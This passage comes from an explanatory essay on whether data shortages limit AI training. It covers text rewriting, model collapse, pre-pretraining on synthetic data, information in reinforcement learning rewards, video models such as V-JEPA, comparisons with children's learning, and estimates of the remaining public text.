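Rewriting training pages gives a model more exposures to each fact, but no new observations of the world. For example, adding seven rewritten versions of every page would turn 15 exposures to a rare fact into 120, in varied wordings. But rewriting every page equally leaves rare facts just as rare relative to others, so a model too small to store every fact may still miss them. To help a model learn rare facts, a developer can make more rewrites of the pages that contain them than of other pages, or train a larger model.

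### Model collapse

If models learn from text that other models wrote, errors and omissions could build up. A model tends to write about common things more reliably than rare ones, so a second model trained on its output would see even fewer rare words and facts. After several rounds they might disappear, which is called model collapse. Kang and colleagues trace the term to Shumailov and others (2023), and also discuss an experiment by Dohmatob and others (2024) in which as little as 1% generated text was enough to cause it.

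In their own experiments, however, mixing rewritten text with web pages lowered the loss, with no sign of damage at the scales they tested. They also estimated the lowest loss possible with unlimited parameters and text, and this estimate was lower for every mixture of real and generated text than for web pages alone.

Generated textbooks gave worse results. The generator wrote them from only keywords or an outline taken from web pages, instead of rewriting a page. Models trained only on these textbooks had a clearly higher loss than models trained on web pages. Kang and colleagues see this as the pattern that research on model collapse predicts. But models trained on a mixture with one third textbooks overtook those trained on pure web text after about 20 billion tokens, so the harm depended on the proportion of textbooks and the length of training.

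Rewriting is probably safer because the generator works from a real page, so it can copy an unusual name or a rare fact that it would never produce from a keyword. It can still drop details or add false ones, and Kang and colleagues found that their generated text had a slightly narrower vocabulary.

The experiments cover a single round of generation, so they don't show what happens if developers repeatedly train a model on rewritten text and use it to rewrite more. A cautious developer would rewrite the original pages each time, so that omissions in one round don't carry over to the next.

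### Training on brackets before text

Some researchers have tried to reduce the amount of text a model needs by first training it on artificial sequences, a stage called pre-pretraining. The sequences contain no facts, but predicting them requires abilities that are also useful for language, such as remembering an earlier symbol or keeping track of nested structures.

In *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) tested pre-pretraining on computer code and three kinds of artificial data. In k-Dyck sequences, every opening bracket needs a matching closing bracket later. In a neural cellular automaton (NCA), a small random network repeatedly updates a grid of symbols, and the model has to predict how the grid will change. In DeclRef, values are given names, and the model later has to produce the value that belongs to a name.

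Earlier work had reported clear benefits from pre-pretraining on NCA data. Stern and colleagues repeated one experiment and found that it lowered perplexity by 5.4%. They then changed the scale of the random numbers that represent tokens at the start of training. This lowered perplexity by 9% without any pre-pretraining, and the model pre-pretrained on NCA data no longer did better than the comparison model. The original benefit had depended on a poorly chosen scale in the comparison model.

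Pre-pretraining helped when text was scarce and models got extra compute for the artificial data. It lowered the loss of models that then trained on 50 million or 100 million tokens of text, even with a good starting point. The benefit disappeared with 1 billion tokens.

But a developer could use that extra compute to train on text instead. To test which use is better, the researchers fixed the total compute and varied the share that went to pre-pretraining.

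| Situation | Set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce text | 100 million tokens of text, 10¹⁸ FLOP, up to 10% on artificial data | Artificial data increased the loss at every share tested |
| Plentiful text | 1, 3 or 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, with 1% or 5% on pre-pretraining | No method significantly lowered the loss |
| Long training | 881 million parameters, 50 billion tokens, 1% of them k-Dyck or NCA | No improvement in loss or average benchmark score |

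In the first situation, repeating the text was a better use of compute than training on any of the artificial data. The shortage of text was not very severe, though. The best models had 561 million to 708 million parameters, so by the usual formula, 10¹⁸ FLOP is enough for only a few passes over 100 million tokens, and the first few passes help almost as much as fresh text. The experiment doesn't show which would be better after 50 passes, when repetition has stopped helping.

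There were a few exceptions on benchmarks at the smallest compute budget. For instance, giving 5% of the compute to DeclRef raised the score on a set of 22 tests from 0.088 to 0.108. But using 1% for a separate stage of ordinary web text raised it to 0.106, so the artificial data may not have caused the improvement.

The models also started to forget what they had learned from the artificial data as soon as training on text began, and their predictions of NCA, bracket sequences and code got worse. Including some of this data in every batch prevented the forgetting, but did not clearly make the models better at predicting text. All the models had fewer than 1 billion parameters, and some improved on individual tests but got worse on others. Pre-pretraining might still help with a narrow skill, but so far it is a poor substitute for text.

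### Rewards for correct answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers or code that has to pass tests. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer. The training program makes the tokens in that attempt more probable if the answer is right, and may make them less probable if it is wrong, before the model tries again.

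The text in each attempt comes from the model, so the only new information is the verdict. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, a right-or-wrong verdict provides on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

A verdict on whether a model's attempt succeeded provides an average of 1 bit of information if the model succeeds half the time, about 0.01 bits if it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, and nothing if it never succeeds. An attempt may be 10,000 tokens long. At the loss of 1.94 nats per token predicted for Chinchilla, that much ordinary text would carry about 28,000 bits. Most of that is detail that no model could predict, but even 1% of it would be 280 bits.

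The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses this comparison to argue that language models still get most of their abilities from imitating text. He suggests that reinforcement learning might provide only 0.01% of the information even if it took up half the training compute. In his invented example, imitation raises the chance of completing a task from 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ to 1 in 1,000, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 90%. The first improvement is worth 322 bits and the second about 10. Byrnes accepts that the second makes a huge practical difference, because few people would use a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts.

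The usual reply is that some bits are much more useful than others. Pretraining teaches a model which pastry a particular bakery is known for, and many other details that most users will never need. Reinforcement learning targets the skills a developer wants. If only one in a thousand bits from pretraining helped with those skills, that would reduce reinforcement learning's disadvantage by a factor of a thousand. A general procedure can also be short, so a small amount of information could change how a model approaches every problem.

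Byrnes suggests that the changes to the parameters are also only about 0.01% of the total, unless the two kinds of training use very different learning rates. Another reply is that a single verdict can change the probability of every token in a long attempt, so the parameters could change a lot in response to very little outside information. This seems right, and it means that bits of information are not a good measure of how much a model's behaviour changes.

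Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches new skills or makes existing ones more reliable. Yue and others (2025), whom Byrnes cites, found that models without this training could usually solve the same problems if they had enough attempts. A team at Nvidia, Liu and others (2025), reported that a trained model solved some problems that the original model never solved, however often it tried. Byrnes is not convinced that solving them required new skills. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. It would solve the whole problem once in 10²⁰ attempts, which in practice means never. If training raised the success rate per step to 95%, it would solve the problem 36% of the time, even though it could already do every step before training.

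Both studies used models that are now old, so they don't settle what current training can do. The 20-step example also shows that the disagreement is partly about what counts as learning to do something, since a person who could do each step of a proof one time in ten, and then learned to do them reliably, would probably say they had learned to prove things.

Reinforcement learning can produce new knowledge in some conditions. DeepMind's AlphaZero surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go by playing against itself, in training runs of up to 72 hours. But a computer can play these games millions of times, and the result is always clear. Few tasks outside games, mathematics and programming are so easy to practise and check.

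### What each method can reach

Suppose a model doesn't know that Baku is the capital of Azerbaijan. If a single page mentions it, rewriting that page in several ways could make the fact easier to learn and retrieve. Training on bracket sequences couldn't help. Reinforcement learning could, but inefficiently, because a model guessing among 200 cities would need about 100 attempts on average. The program checking the answers would also need to contain the right one already, so the developer might as well put it in the training text.

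Reinforcement learning has the advantage for multi-step arithmetic because a program can produce endless problems and check the answers, without anyone writing out the solutions. Pretraining on text still matters because the model must be able to solve some problems at the start. Rewriting text as worked problems may help it do so, and its successful attempts can become training text for another model.

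Many skills can't be checked automatically. No program can reliably decide whether a historical argument is fair or a piece of advice is wise, so a model learning such skills depends more on examples that people have written. Rewriting those examples can present them in new ways but can't add new judgments.

Compute can therefore supply missing wordings and practice, but usually not missing observations. The exception is when a computer can run the thing the model is learning about. If a model writes a program and runs it, the result can show how the software behaves even if nobody has written about it.

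## Learning from images and video, and the comparison with children

Cameras can supply most of the missing observations that compute can't, so video is the obvious next source of training data. In experiments so far, models have learned some basic properties of objects from a few days of video, but thousands of times as much video has barely improved their results on harder tests of physical understanding. Children learn from far fewer words than models do, and perhaps with less computation, which suggests that the models' learning method is part of the problem.

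### A four-year-old's data in bytes

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who long led AI research at Meta, argues that text contains too little data to teach a model how the world works. According to his current figures in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, all the text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person 400,000 years to read, and a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through vision alone.

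In an earlier version of the argument, which Le (2025) reproduces in *Model Distillation*, the child was well ahead. A child of four has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and each eye sends signals to the brain through about a million nerve fibres:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million fibres × 10 bytes per second ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

A training corpus of 10 trillion tokens, at 2 bytes per token, is 2 × 10¹³ bytes. The child therefore has 58 times as much data, a ratio that LeCun rounded to 50.

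The current figure of 10¹⁴ bytes implies slightly less than 1 byte per second for each fibre, a tenth of the earlier rate. Other estimates put the flow through the optic nerves at 1 to 10 megabits per second, which would give the child between 7 × 10¹² and 7 × 10¹³ bytes. The child's total varies by a factor of about 160 depending on the assumed rate, so counting bytes can't settle whether children or models have more data.

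Gwern objects to counting raw bytes at all, because most of what people see is repetitive and predictable. Someone who looks at a computer screen for an hour receives an enormous number of bytes but little new information. He says that estimates of the information in an image usually come to the equivalent of a few hundred or a few thousand tokens, and that small models easily learn to produce images. In many systems that generate images from text, the part that reads the text is larger than the part that produces the image.

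Gwern's figure leads to a very different total. If a child sees one new image per second, and each is worth 1,000 tokens, four years of vision come to

16,000 × 3,600 × 1,000 ≈ 58 billion tokens

or about 0.4% of the 15 trillion tokens of text in a large training run. Even 25 images per second, with no discount for repetition, would make only 1.4 trillion. But a thousand tokens may be enough to record what is in a picture and still lose the fine detail of movement and contact, which is also what text leaves out.

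LeCun answers that models need redundancy to learn without labels. A model can fill in a hidden part of a video only if the visible part contains clues to it. He is right that a regularity has to recur before a model can learn it, but Gwern is also right that further examples then teach less and less. A child who has watched thousands of objects fall learns little from the next one. The important quantity is the number of regularities that video contains and text doesn't, which neither bytes nor tokens measure.

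Gwern's second objection is that deaf and blind people often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. This is strong evidence that reasoning doesn't depend on a huge flow of visual data, but much weaker evidence that text is enough, because a blind child still handles objects, moves through rooms and hears what happens when something drops. The objection is also about reasoning ability, which a person can have without knowing visual facts such as how a shadow moves across a wall.

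### Testing physics by surprise

LeCun proposed the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, as a way to learn from video. A model that predicts every pixel of the next frame has to predict unpredictable details, such as the position of each leaf on a tree, and tends to produce a blurry average. A JEPA model encodes the video as an abstract representation and predicts that instead of the pixels. The representation can include the tree without the position of each leaf.

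Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested whether V-JEPA, the video version, learns basic physics. During training, V-JEPA sees a video with large blocks hidden and predicts the representation of the missing parts. The test comes from research on infants, who look longer at events that seem impossible. The researchers showed the model pairs of videos that differed in one event, which was possible in one video and impossible in the other. In an impossible video, for instance, a ball rolls behind a screen and never comes out. The model repeatedly predicted the representation of the next frames, and the researchers measured how far each prediction was from what followed. The model got a pair right if its total error was higher for the impossible video. Guessing would score 50%.

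The best V-JEPA model scored 98% on a benchmark called IntPhys, but only 66% and 62% on two others, GRASP and InfLevel. A model that predicts pixels and two chatbots that accept video, including Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored little better than networks with random parameters. The chatbots are now old, and the comparison with them is less direct because they had to answer a question in words.

A smaller version of V-JEPA did much better on some properties than on others:

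| Property | Benchmark | V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objects still exist | IntPhys | 86% | 51% |
| Objects move along unbroken paths | IntPhys | 86% | 51% |
| Objects keep their shape | IntPhys | 84% | 52% |
| Unsupported objects fall | GRASP | 98% | 58% |
| Gravity | GRASP | 75% | 55% |
| Inertia | GRASP | 62% | 54% |
| Objects keep their colour, can't pass through each other, and collide realistically | GRASP | No significant gain | – |

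The model therefore learned more about how single objects behave than about how objects affect each other. Garrido and colleagues suggest that the training videos may show too few collisions, or that the model, which sees only 3 or 4 seconds at a time, may process too few frames per second to follow them. They also suggest that a learner may need to handle objects itself to understand how they interact.

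To find out how much video the model needed, the researchers kept the compute fixed and reduced the number of different videos. Every model processed the equivalent of 30 years of video from HowTo100M, a collection of online tutorials. One was trained on the whole collection, about 15 years of video, twice. Another was trained on only 128 hours of video, repeated about 2,000 times, and still scored over 70% on every property considered. A model with 115 million parameters scored over 85%. Neither the amount of data nor model size limited performance much on these simple properties.

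V-JEPA may tolerate so much repetition because its training hides different parts of the video on each pass, just as a masked diffusion model's training hides different words.

The choice of videos mattered more than the amount. V-JEPA scored close to chance when trained only on short clips of people performing simple actions with objects, such as throwing something. Those clips total about 168 hours, but the model scored much better when trained on just 128 hours of tutorials.

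### The same models on a harder test

IntPhys shows simple scenes, and its successor, IntPhys 2, adds moving shadows, changing light, natural obstacles and moving cameras. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) used IntPhys 2 to compare models trained on very different videos. One source was SAYCam, 472 hours of recordings from cameras worn by three young children.

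| Training video | Model | Score on IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 128 hours of tutorials | V-JEPA | 54% |
| 472 hours from children's head cameras | V-JEPA | 50% |
| 472 hours from children's head cameras | VideoMAE, which predicts pixels | 53% |
| 1.73 million hours of mixed video | V-JEPA 2 | 52% |
| People | – | 96% |

The first model in the table comes from Garrido and colleagues' experiment, where it scored above 70%, but what it learned about hidden objects in simple scenes evidently didn't carry over to more realistic ones. V-JEPA 2 trained on about 13,000 times as many hours of video and did no better, so a lack of ordinary video can't be the only problem. Video from a child's point of view didn't help either.

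The scores may understate what the models know. Su and colleagues found that the error curves for possible and impossible videos were very similar, so a little noise can determine which average is higher. SAYCam also captures only a sample of what a child sees. The child with the most footage contributed 194 hours over about two years, roughly 2% of the child's waking time, and a head camera does not record touch or muscle movements. The researchers suspect that this missing record of action is important.

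### A million hours of video and 62 hours of robots

V-JEPA 2 combines ordinary video with a small amount of action data. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025) trained it on over a million hours of internet video and measured how much each change to the original recipe added to average accuracy on six tests of recognising objects, activities and movements. The last column shows each gain divided by the number of doublings, so that the inputs can be compared.

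| Change | Increase | Gain | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| More videos, from 2 million to 22 million | 11 times | 1.0 points | 0.3 |
| Larger model, from 300 million to 1 billion parameters | 3.3 times | 1.5 points | 0.9 |
| Longer training, from 90,000 to 252,000 updates | 2.8 times | 0.8 points | 0.5 |

By this measure, doubling the model's size helped about three times as much as doubling the number of videos. The researchers made the changes one after another, so a different order might give different gains, but compute seems to have limited recognition more than the number of videos did. In a separate comparison, a model trained on a filtered part of a large YouTube collection scored 1.4 points higher than one trained on all of it, a bigger gain than from using 11 times as many videos.

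A model that recognises actions can't necessarily predict the effects of its own, so the researchers then froze V-JEPA 2 and trained a second network on its output. This network has 300 million parameters and learned from under 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. Given the current camera image and a movement of the arm, it predicts the representation of the next image.

The robot uses these predictions to plan. It receives a picture of the goal, such as a cup in a new position. The program tries out many possible movements inside the network, chooses the ones whose predicted result is closest to the goal picture, carries out the first movement, looks again and makes a new plan. The researchers tested it in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten attempts per task in each:

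| Task | V-JEPA 2 with robot data | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and put it elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and put it elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

Octo, a robot model that imitates demonstrations, had learned from over a million of them before additional training on the same collection of robot data. Assran and colleagues also tested Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours of video. In the one laboratory where they compared it, Cosmos never succeeded in picking up an object and putting it elsewhere, and it took 4 minutes to plan each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2. V-JEPA 2 did best with less video than Cosmos and less robot data than Octo, which suggests that its method made the difference, but the three systems differ in too many ways to isolate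 one cause.

These tasks are still very simple. For picking up and placing, the researchers supplied pictures of the intermediate steps, and they tried several camera positions by hand until one worked. Prediction errors also build up over longer plans. The experiment shows that training on video can prepare a model to learn from very little action data, at least when the actions are easy.

### Physical laws outside the training range

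Video generators offer a different test because they draw every frame, so anyone can check whether the motion is correct. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained generators from scratch on videos from a simple two-dimensional simulator. One set showed a ball moving at constant speed, another showed two balls colliding, and a third showed a ball falling in a curve. The model was given the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speed, and had to draw the rest. The researchers then measured the error in the balls' speeds.

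For balls moving at constant speed, a model with 22 million parameters trained on 30,000 videos had an error of 0.022. A model with 310 million parameters trained on 3 million videos had an error of 0.012, close to the 0.010 measured for a perfect video. These tests used new balls with sizes and speeds within the training range. When either was outside that range, the larger model's error rose to 0.427, and neither more videos nor more parameters reduced such errors.

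These models seem to copy the most similar training example instead of learning that objects keep moving at the same speed, a rule that would also apply at unfamiliar speeds. After training on fast balls moving in both directions, a model might make a slow ball in a test video suddenly turn round. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model could turn a red square into a ball, because it gave more weight to colour than to shape.

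Models did much better on new combinations of familiar objects. Each video showed four of eight kinds of object falling and colliding. The models trained on 60 of the 70 possible combinations and were tested on the other 10. With 600,000 training videos, people judged 67% of the generated videos physically implausible. With 6 million, the share fell to 10%.

A larger and more varied dataset helps in a limited way, by leaving fewer situations outside the training range. Real video covers far more situations than the simulator did, so a video generator could look right almost all the time without having learned a law, much like the network that predicted planetary orbits without learning the law of gravity. The failure is also specific to small models trained from scratch on one kind of motion, so it doesn't prove that larger video models will fail in the same way.

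Papers differ on how well newer video generators capture physics. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) says Google's Veo 3 can generate videos of a basketball bouncing downstairs that are consistent with gravity and momentum. *World Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that generators reproduce patterns that usually accompany correct physics, but that nothing ensures their output follows physical laws. Both can be true, because a ball on a staircase is a familiar scene that a generator could reproduce from such patterns. The survey leaves open whether a model can learn how the world works by watching or has to act on it.

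### Whether vision needs more data than language

Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, repeated the Chinchilla experiment for models that learn text and images together. For images, the models learn to remove artificial noise from a representation of the picture. The researchers found the best split of compute separately for text and for images, and fitted

best parameters ∝ C^*a*, best tokens ∝ C^*b*, with *a* + *b* = 1

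where C is the compute.

| | *a* | *b* | Parameters for 10 times the compute | Tokens for 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.47 | 0.53 | 3.0 times | 3.4 times |
| Images | 0.37 | 0.63 | 2.3 times | 4.3 times |

For text, the best use of extra compute is close to Chinchilla's rule of growing model size and data at the same rate. For images, extra compute should go mostly into more data. This difference matters little for small models but grows with model size. The amount of image data needed per token of text is 14 times as high at 100 billion parameters as at 1 billion, and 51 times as high at 1 trillion. A single dense model can't have the best amount of both, so a developer has to train it on too few images or too much text.

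Mixture-of-experts models reduce the conflict because they add parameters with little extra compute. Their values of *b* are closer together, at 0.59 for text and 0.64 for images. Tong and colleagues found that their models used more experts for text than for images, though they weren't designed to, which fits the finding that facts need storage. *NaViL* (2025) cites another study of multimodal models that also found that extra tokens help more than extra active parameters as compute grows.

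"Data-hungry" here describes how best to divide compute between model size and data, not a shortage of images or video. These are far less scarce than good text, so compute may be the tighter limit for now. The forecast for a trillion parameters is a long extrapolation from runs of up to 10²¹ FLOP, about a six-thousandth of the compute used to train Llama-3 70B. The researchers measured vision by the error on captioned still images, so the exponents may not hold for learning physics from video.

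The same study also tested whether video adds knowledge that text lacks. The researchers trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text and another on the same text plus about as many tokens of video. The second predicted ordinary web text about as well as the first, or very slightly better, so the video did no harm to language but added little that helps predict text. This supports Gwern's observation that adding other media has not made models learn text much faster. A gain in physical common sense might not show in the average loss, though, because so few tokens depend on it.

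Video helped much more on a spatial task, in which a model sees four pictures from a moving robot and a description of the next movement, and predicts the next view. Training on 50 billion tokens of such recordings plus 50 billion of ordinary video worked better than training on 100 billion tokens of the recordings alone. With 200 billion tokens in total, performance was close to its best when only 1% of them came from the robots. As with V-JEPA 2, general video made up for a shortage of action data. However, moving through a building is easier to predict than handling objects, because the scene mostly stays the same while the camera moves.

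### How many words and pictures a child needs

Frank (2023) estimates that children who hear little language hear about 100,000 words a month, or around 6 million by the age of 5 and 30 million by 20. Children who grow up around more language hear up to ten times as many per month, so the total by the age of 12 ranges from about 14 million to 144 million. Frank's rough upper limit for a 20-year-old who reads a lot is 400 million.

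At 1.3 tokens per word, these totals for a 20-year-old are 39 million and 520 million tokens. A training run of 15 trillion tokens contains between 29,000 and 385,000 times as much. Frank points out that even a child at the bottom of the range can learn the rules of a new board game at school. The BabyLM models, which trained on similar amounts of text, scored near chance even on elementary world knowledge.

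Children also see what people are talking about, so researchers have trained models on recordings of what a child sees and hears. Vong and others used footage and sound from one child's head camera. According to Scientific American, a basic model with no built-in assumptions about how words work learned to match words with images from 61 hours of these recordings. Orhan, Lake and others trained general-purpose networks on SAYCam video without labels, and Su and colleagues report that these networks learned useful representations of objects.

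A small amount of a child's experience is therefore enough for today's methods to learn what some things look like and what they are called. Neural networks easily learn such associations between things that appear together. But two different kinds of model trained on the same kind of footage scored near chance on IntPhys 2, although infants under a year old expect hidden objects to continue to exist. The gap between models and children seems to be widest when the learner has to predict what will happen.

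### The computing power of a childhood

A child might make up for scarce data with enormous computing power. Nobody can measure the brain's computation directly, but the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith reviewed several ways of estimating it in 2020 and arrived at a range of roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, with 10¹⁵ more likely than not to be enough to match what the brain does. Twenty years last about 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds. The comparison uses Llama-3 70B, which took

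6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a round figure for a much larger model, since the leading developers rarely publish their compute.

| Brain, FLOP per second | Total by age 20 | Llama-3 70B used | A run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 6.3 × 10²¹ | 1,000 times as much | 16,000 times as much |
| 10¹⁵ | 6.3 × 10²³ | 10 times as much | 160 times as much |
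| 10¹⁷ | 6.3 × 10²⁵ | a tenth as much | 1.6 times as much |

The middle estimate suggests that people need less compute than a large training run. But the estimates span a factor of 10,000, and at the highest, a 20-year-old has used ten times as much compute as it took to train Llama-3 70B. The estimates also cover everything the brain does, including breathing, balance and recognising faces, and they count the compute for using what it has learned as well as for learning it. People clearly need less text than models do, and they probably need less compute than the largest training runs, though this is uncertain for smaller runs.

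People also have much more compute available for each token of language than models do. On the middle estimate, the brain performs between 1.2 × 10¹⁵ and 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations for every token a person encounters by the age of 20. Training Llama-3 70B took 4.2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, thousands of times fewer. However, most of the brain's operations have nothing to do with words.

If that were the whole explanation, developers could close the gap by using more compute on less text, but current methods gain too little from this. The best ensemble that Kim and others trained used roughly 10,000 times the usual compute to match the effect of 3.75 times as much text. The gap in text is far larger, at least 29,000 times, so something about how people learn, or what they start with, must account for much of it.

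### Evolution, exploration and brain size

Evolution is the most common explanation for what people are born with. A newborn's brain results from hundreds of millions of years of selection, and a fair comparison might count that selection as part of the training. But the human genome limits how much evolution can pass on. It has about 3 billion letters worth 2 bits each, or 750 megabytes, which is far too little to specify the strength of every connection in the brain. It could hold a wiring plan, rules for learning, and some expectations about objects and people.

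Garrido and colleagues' results suggest that some of those expectations don't have to be inborn, since a network with random starting parameters learned that hidden objects continue to exist. Gwern doubts that human brains use a special design, because they look like enlarged primate brains and because ravens and parrots do remarkable things with much smaller ones. This is evidence against a uniquely human method, but other animals could share a method that computers lack. If evolution did find a better way to learn, a developer would only have to discover it, without repeating the search that produced it.

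Studies of the brain have not found such a method so far. Gwern says that every proposed learning rule that neurons could carry out has performed worse than, or at best about as well as, backpropagation, the standard way of updating a network. He also points out that trained networks can learn quickly from small amounts of data, such as an unfamiliar language from a book. The inefficiency may therefore lie mostly in pretraining, when a model starts with nothing.

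Children also choose their own data. A toddler who wonders whether a cup will break can push it off the table, whereas a model can learn this from video only if its training data includes one that shows it. In theory, a learner who always picks the most informative example can improve exponentially with the number of examples, rather than by a slow power law, and Gwern accepts that this could explain the entire gap. But he doubts that children explore that well. They may watch the same video hundreds of times, and they seem to act largely at random when they try a computer game.

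Random actions might be more useful than he allows. The Manhattan networks learned more from random routes than from efficient ones, because the random routes showed where wrong turns led. A child who drops a spoon twenty times gets the same kind of evidence, and also feels that they caused the fall. If this matters, models lack data after all, specifically records of what happens when someone tries something.

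Finally, brains are very large networks, and larger networks learn more from each example. LeCun estimates that a cat has 800 million neurons with 2,000 connections each, or 1.6 trillion connections. Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* quotes him saying that the largest language models of early 2024 had about as many parameters. Gwern cites a very loose figure of 100 trillion connections for a human brain, about 60 times as many as a cat's. LeCun's comparison suggests that size isn't enough, because a model as large as a cat's brain still doesn't understand the physical world as a cat does. But some neuroscientists think a connection stores as much as thousands of parameters, in which case the models are still much smaller than a cat's brain.

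With current methods, making a model larger would not fully make up for having much less text. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, an infinitely large model trained for one pass on 520 million tokens would have a loss of about 3.17 nats, compared with 1.97 for Chinchilla. The formula is unreliable this far outside the range of the training runs it was fitted to, but the difference is large.

Gwern suspects that developers train large networks in the wrong way. He proposes training models with many trillions of parameters on a small, varied and carefully filtered corpus, for relatively few steps and with very high learning rates. Such a model would predict badly for most of its training and memorise little, then move abruptly to a solution that generalises as people do. He calls the idea speculative. If it worked, the breakthrough would be a new training method, but only developers with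 enough compute to train enormous models could use it.

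## How far current training has got

Leading developers don't appear to have tried Gwern's proposal. They still train models to predict tens of trillions of tokens, and the largest disclosed training sets are within a few doublings of all the usable public text. Yet the best models miss most of the rarest facts that researchers have tested. Models have improved fastest at skills for which developers can choose or make special training data.

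### Sizes, tokens and compute

Alibaba's Qwen3 models trained on about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages, according to *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026). That is more than twice as much text as Llama 3 trained on and about 26 times as much as Chinchilla did. Other models generated some of it, so the amount of human writing is smaller.

The newest open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are very large mixture-of-experts models. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token (ABC Money, *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model*, 2026). Mistral Large 4 has 1 trillion and uses 49 billion per token (Franzen, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, 2026).

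Developers say much less about training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists 16 notable open releases, and none includes the description of training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires.

Where a token count is missing, the hardware gives a rough idea. Mistral trained Large 4 for about two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. If each chip can do at most 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the training run achieved a third of that, the total was

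4,000 × 5.2 million seconds × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 1/3 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At 6 × 49 billion operations per token, this is enough compute to train on almost 60 trillion tokens. The true number could easily be half that, since mixture-of-experts models are hard to run efficiently and later stages of training may have taken some of the time.

Outsiders have to rely on leaks to estimate the training compute of closed models. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, an essay on the economics of training, estimates GPT-4's compute in three ways. Reports of 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens imply about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Reports of 25,000 chips running for three months at 33% efficiency give the same figure. OpenAI's habit of increasing compute a hundredfold with each full generation implies 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The essay estimates that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4.

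| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 280 billion, reported | 13 trillion, reported | 2–3 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama-3 70B (2024) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | Unknown | Unknown | 2–3 × 10²⁶ |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (2025) | 3.3 billion | 36 trillion | 7 × 10²³ |
| Mistral Large 4 (2026) | 49 billion | Up to 60 trillion, calculated | Up to 2 × 10²⁵, calculated |

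Nobody seems to have published a compute estimate for the leading closed models of 2026. Judging by the table, though, training a large open model now seems to take roughly as much compute as training GPT-4 did three years earlier.

### How much text is left

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues made the most detailed estimate of the world's stock of public text in *Will we run out of data?* (2022), and revised it in 2024. They started from the roughly 250 billion web pages in Google's index. At about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and about 4 bytes per token, those pages hold roughly 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allowed for the uncertainty in each number gave a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

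Much of the text on the web is junk. Villalobos and colleagues concluded from earlier filtering experiments that developers could use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without making models much worse. The low end comes from an experiment in which a model did best when trained on a tenth of the original crawl.

The number of doublings left is log₂(usable text / text already used). Starting from Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens:

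| Stock of text | Tokens | Doublings left |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the indexed web | 51 trillion | 0.5 |
| 40% of the indexed web | 204 trillion | 2.5 |
| Effective stock, counting repeats | 300 trillion | 3.1 |

The last row comes from Epoch AI's summary of *Will we run out of data?*, which gives a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. That is 1.5 to 4.8 doublings, but it includes the extra value of training on the same text several times.

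Fresh text alone therefore probably allows between half a doubling and two and a half doublings. The range would be wider if it included the uncertainty about the size of the web. If the lowest figures in both ranges were right, the usable stock would be only 13 trillion tokens, which is less than Llama 3 trained on, so they probably can't both be right.

Training sets grew about 2.4-fold per year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, they would double two and a half times in about two years. Villalobos and colleagues expected a model to use the whole effective stock of text in 2028, with a plausible range of 2026 to 2032. They expected this to happen about a year earlier if developers kept training models on more text than is compute-optimal. No later edition of the estimate seems to exist.

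The last doublings of training text may also lower the average loss very little. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, 36 trillion tokens leave 0.023 nats of loss due to finite text, and two and a half more doublings would remove about half of that. These estimates extrapolate a long way from much smaller runs. Even a hundredth of a nat can represent a very large number of rare facts, if the model has room for them.

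Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens of text that isn't public, but using it would violate people's privacy, and no single developer has access to all of it. Even if developers could use this text, it would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half. Paying people to write more wouldn't help much either. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

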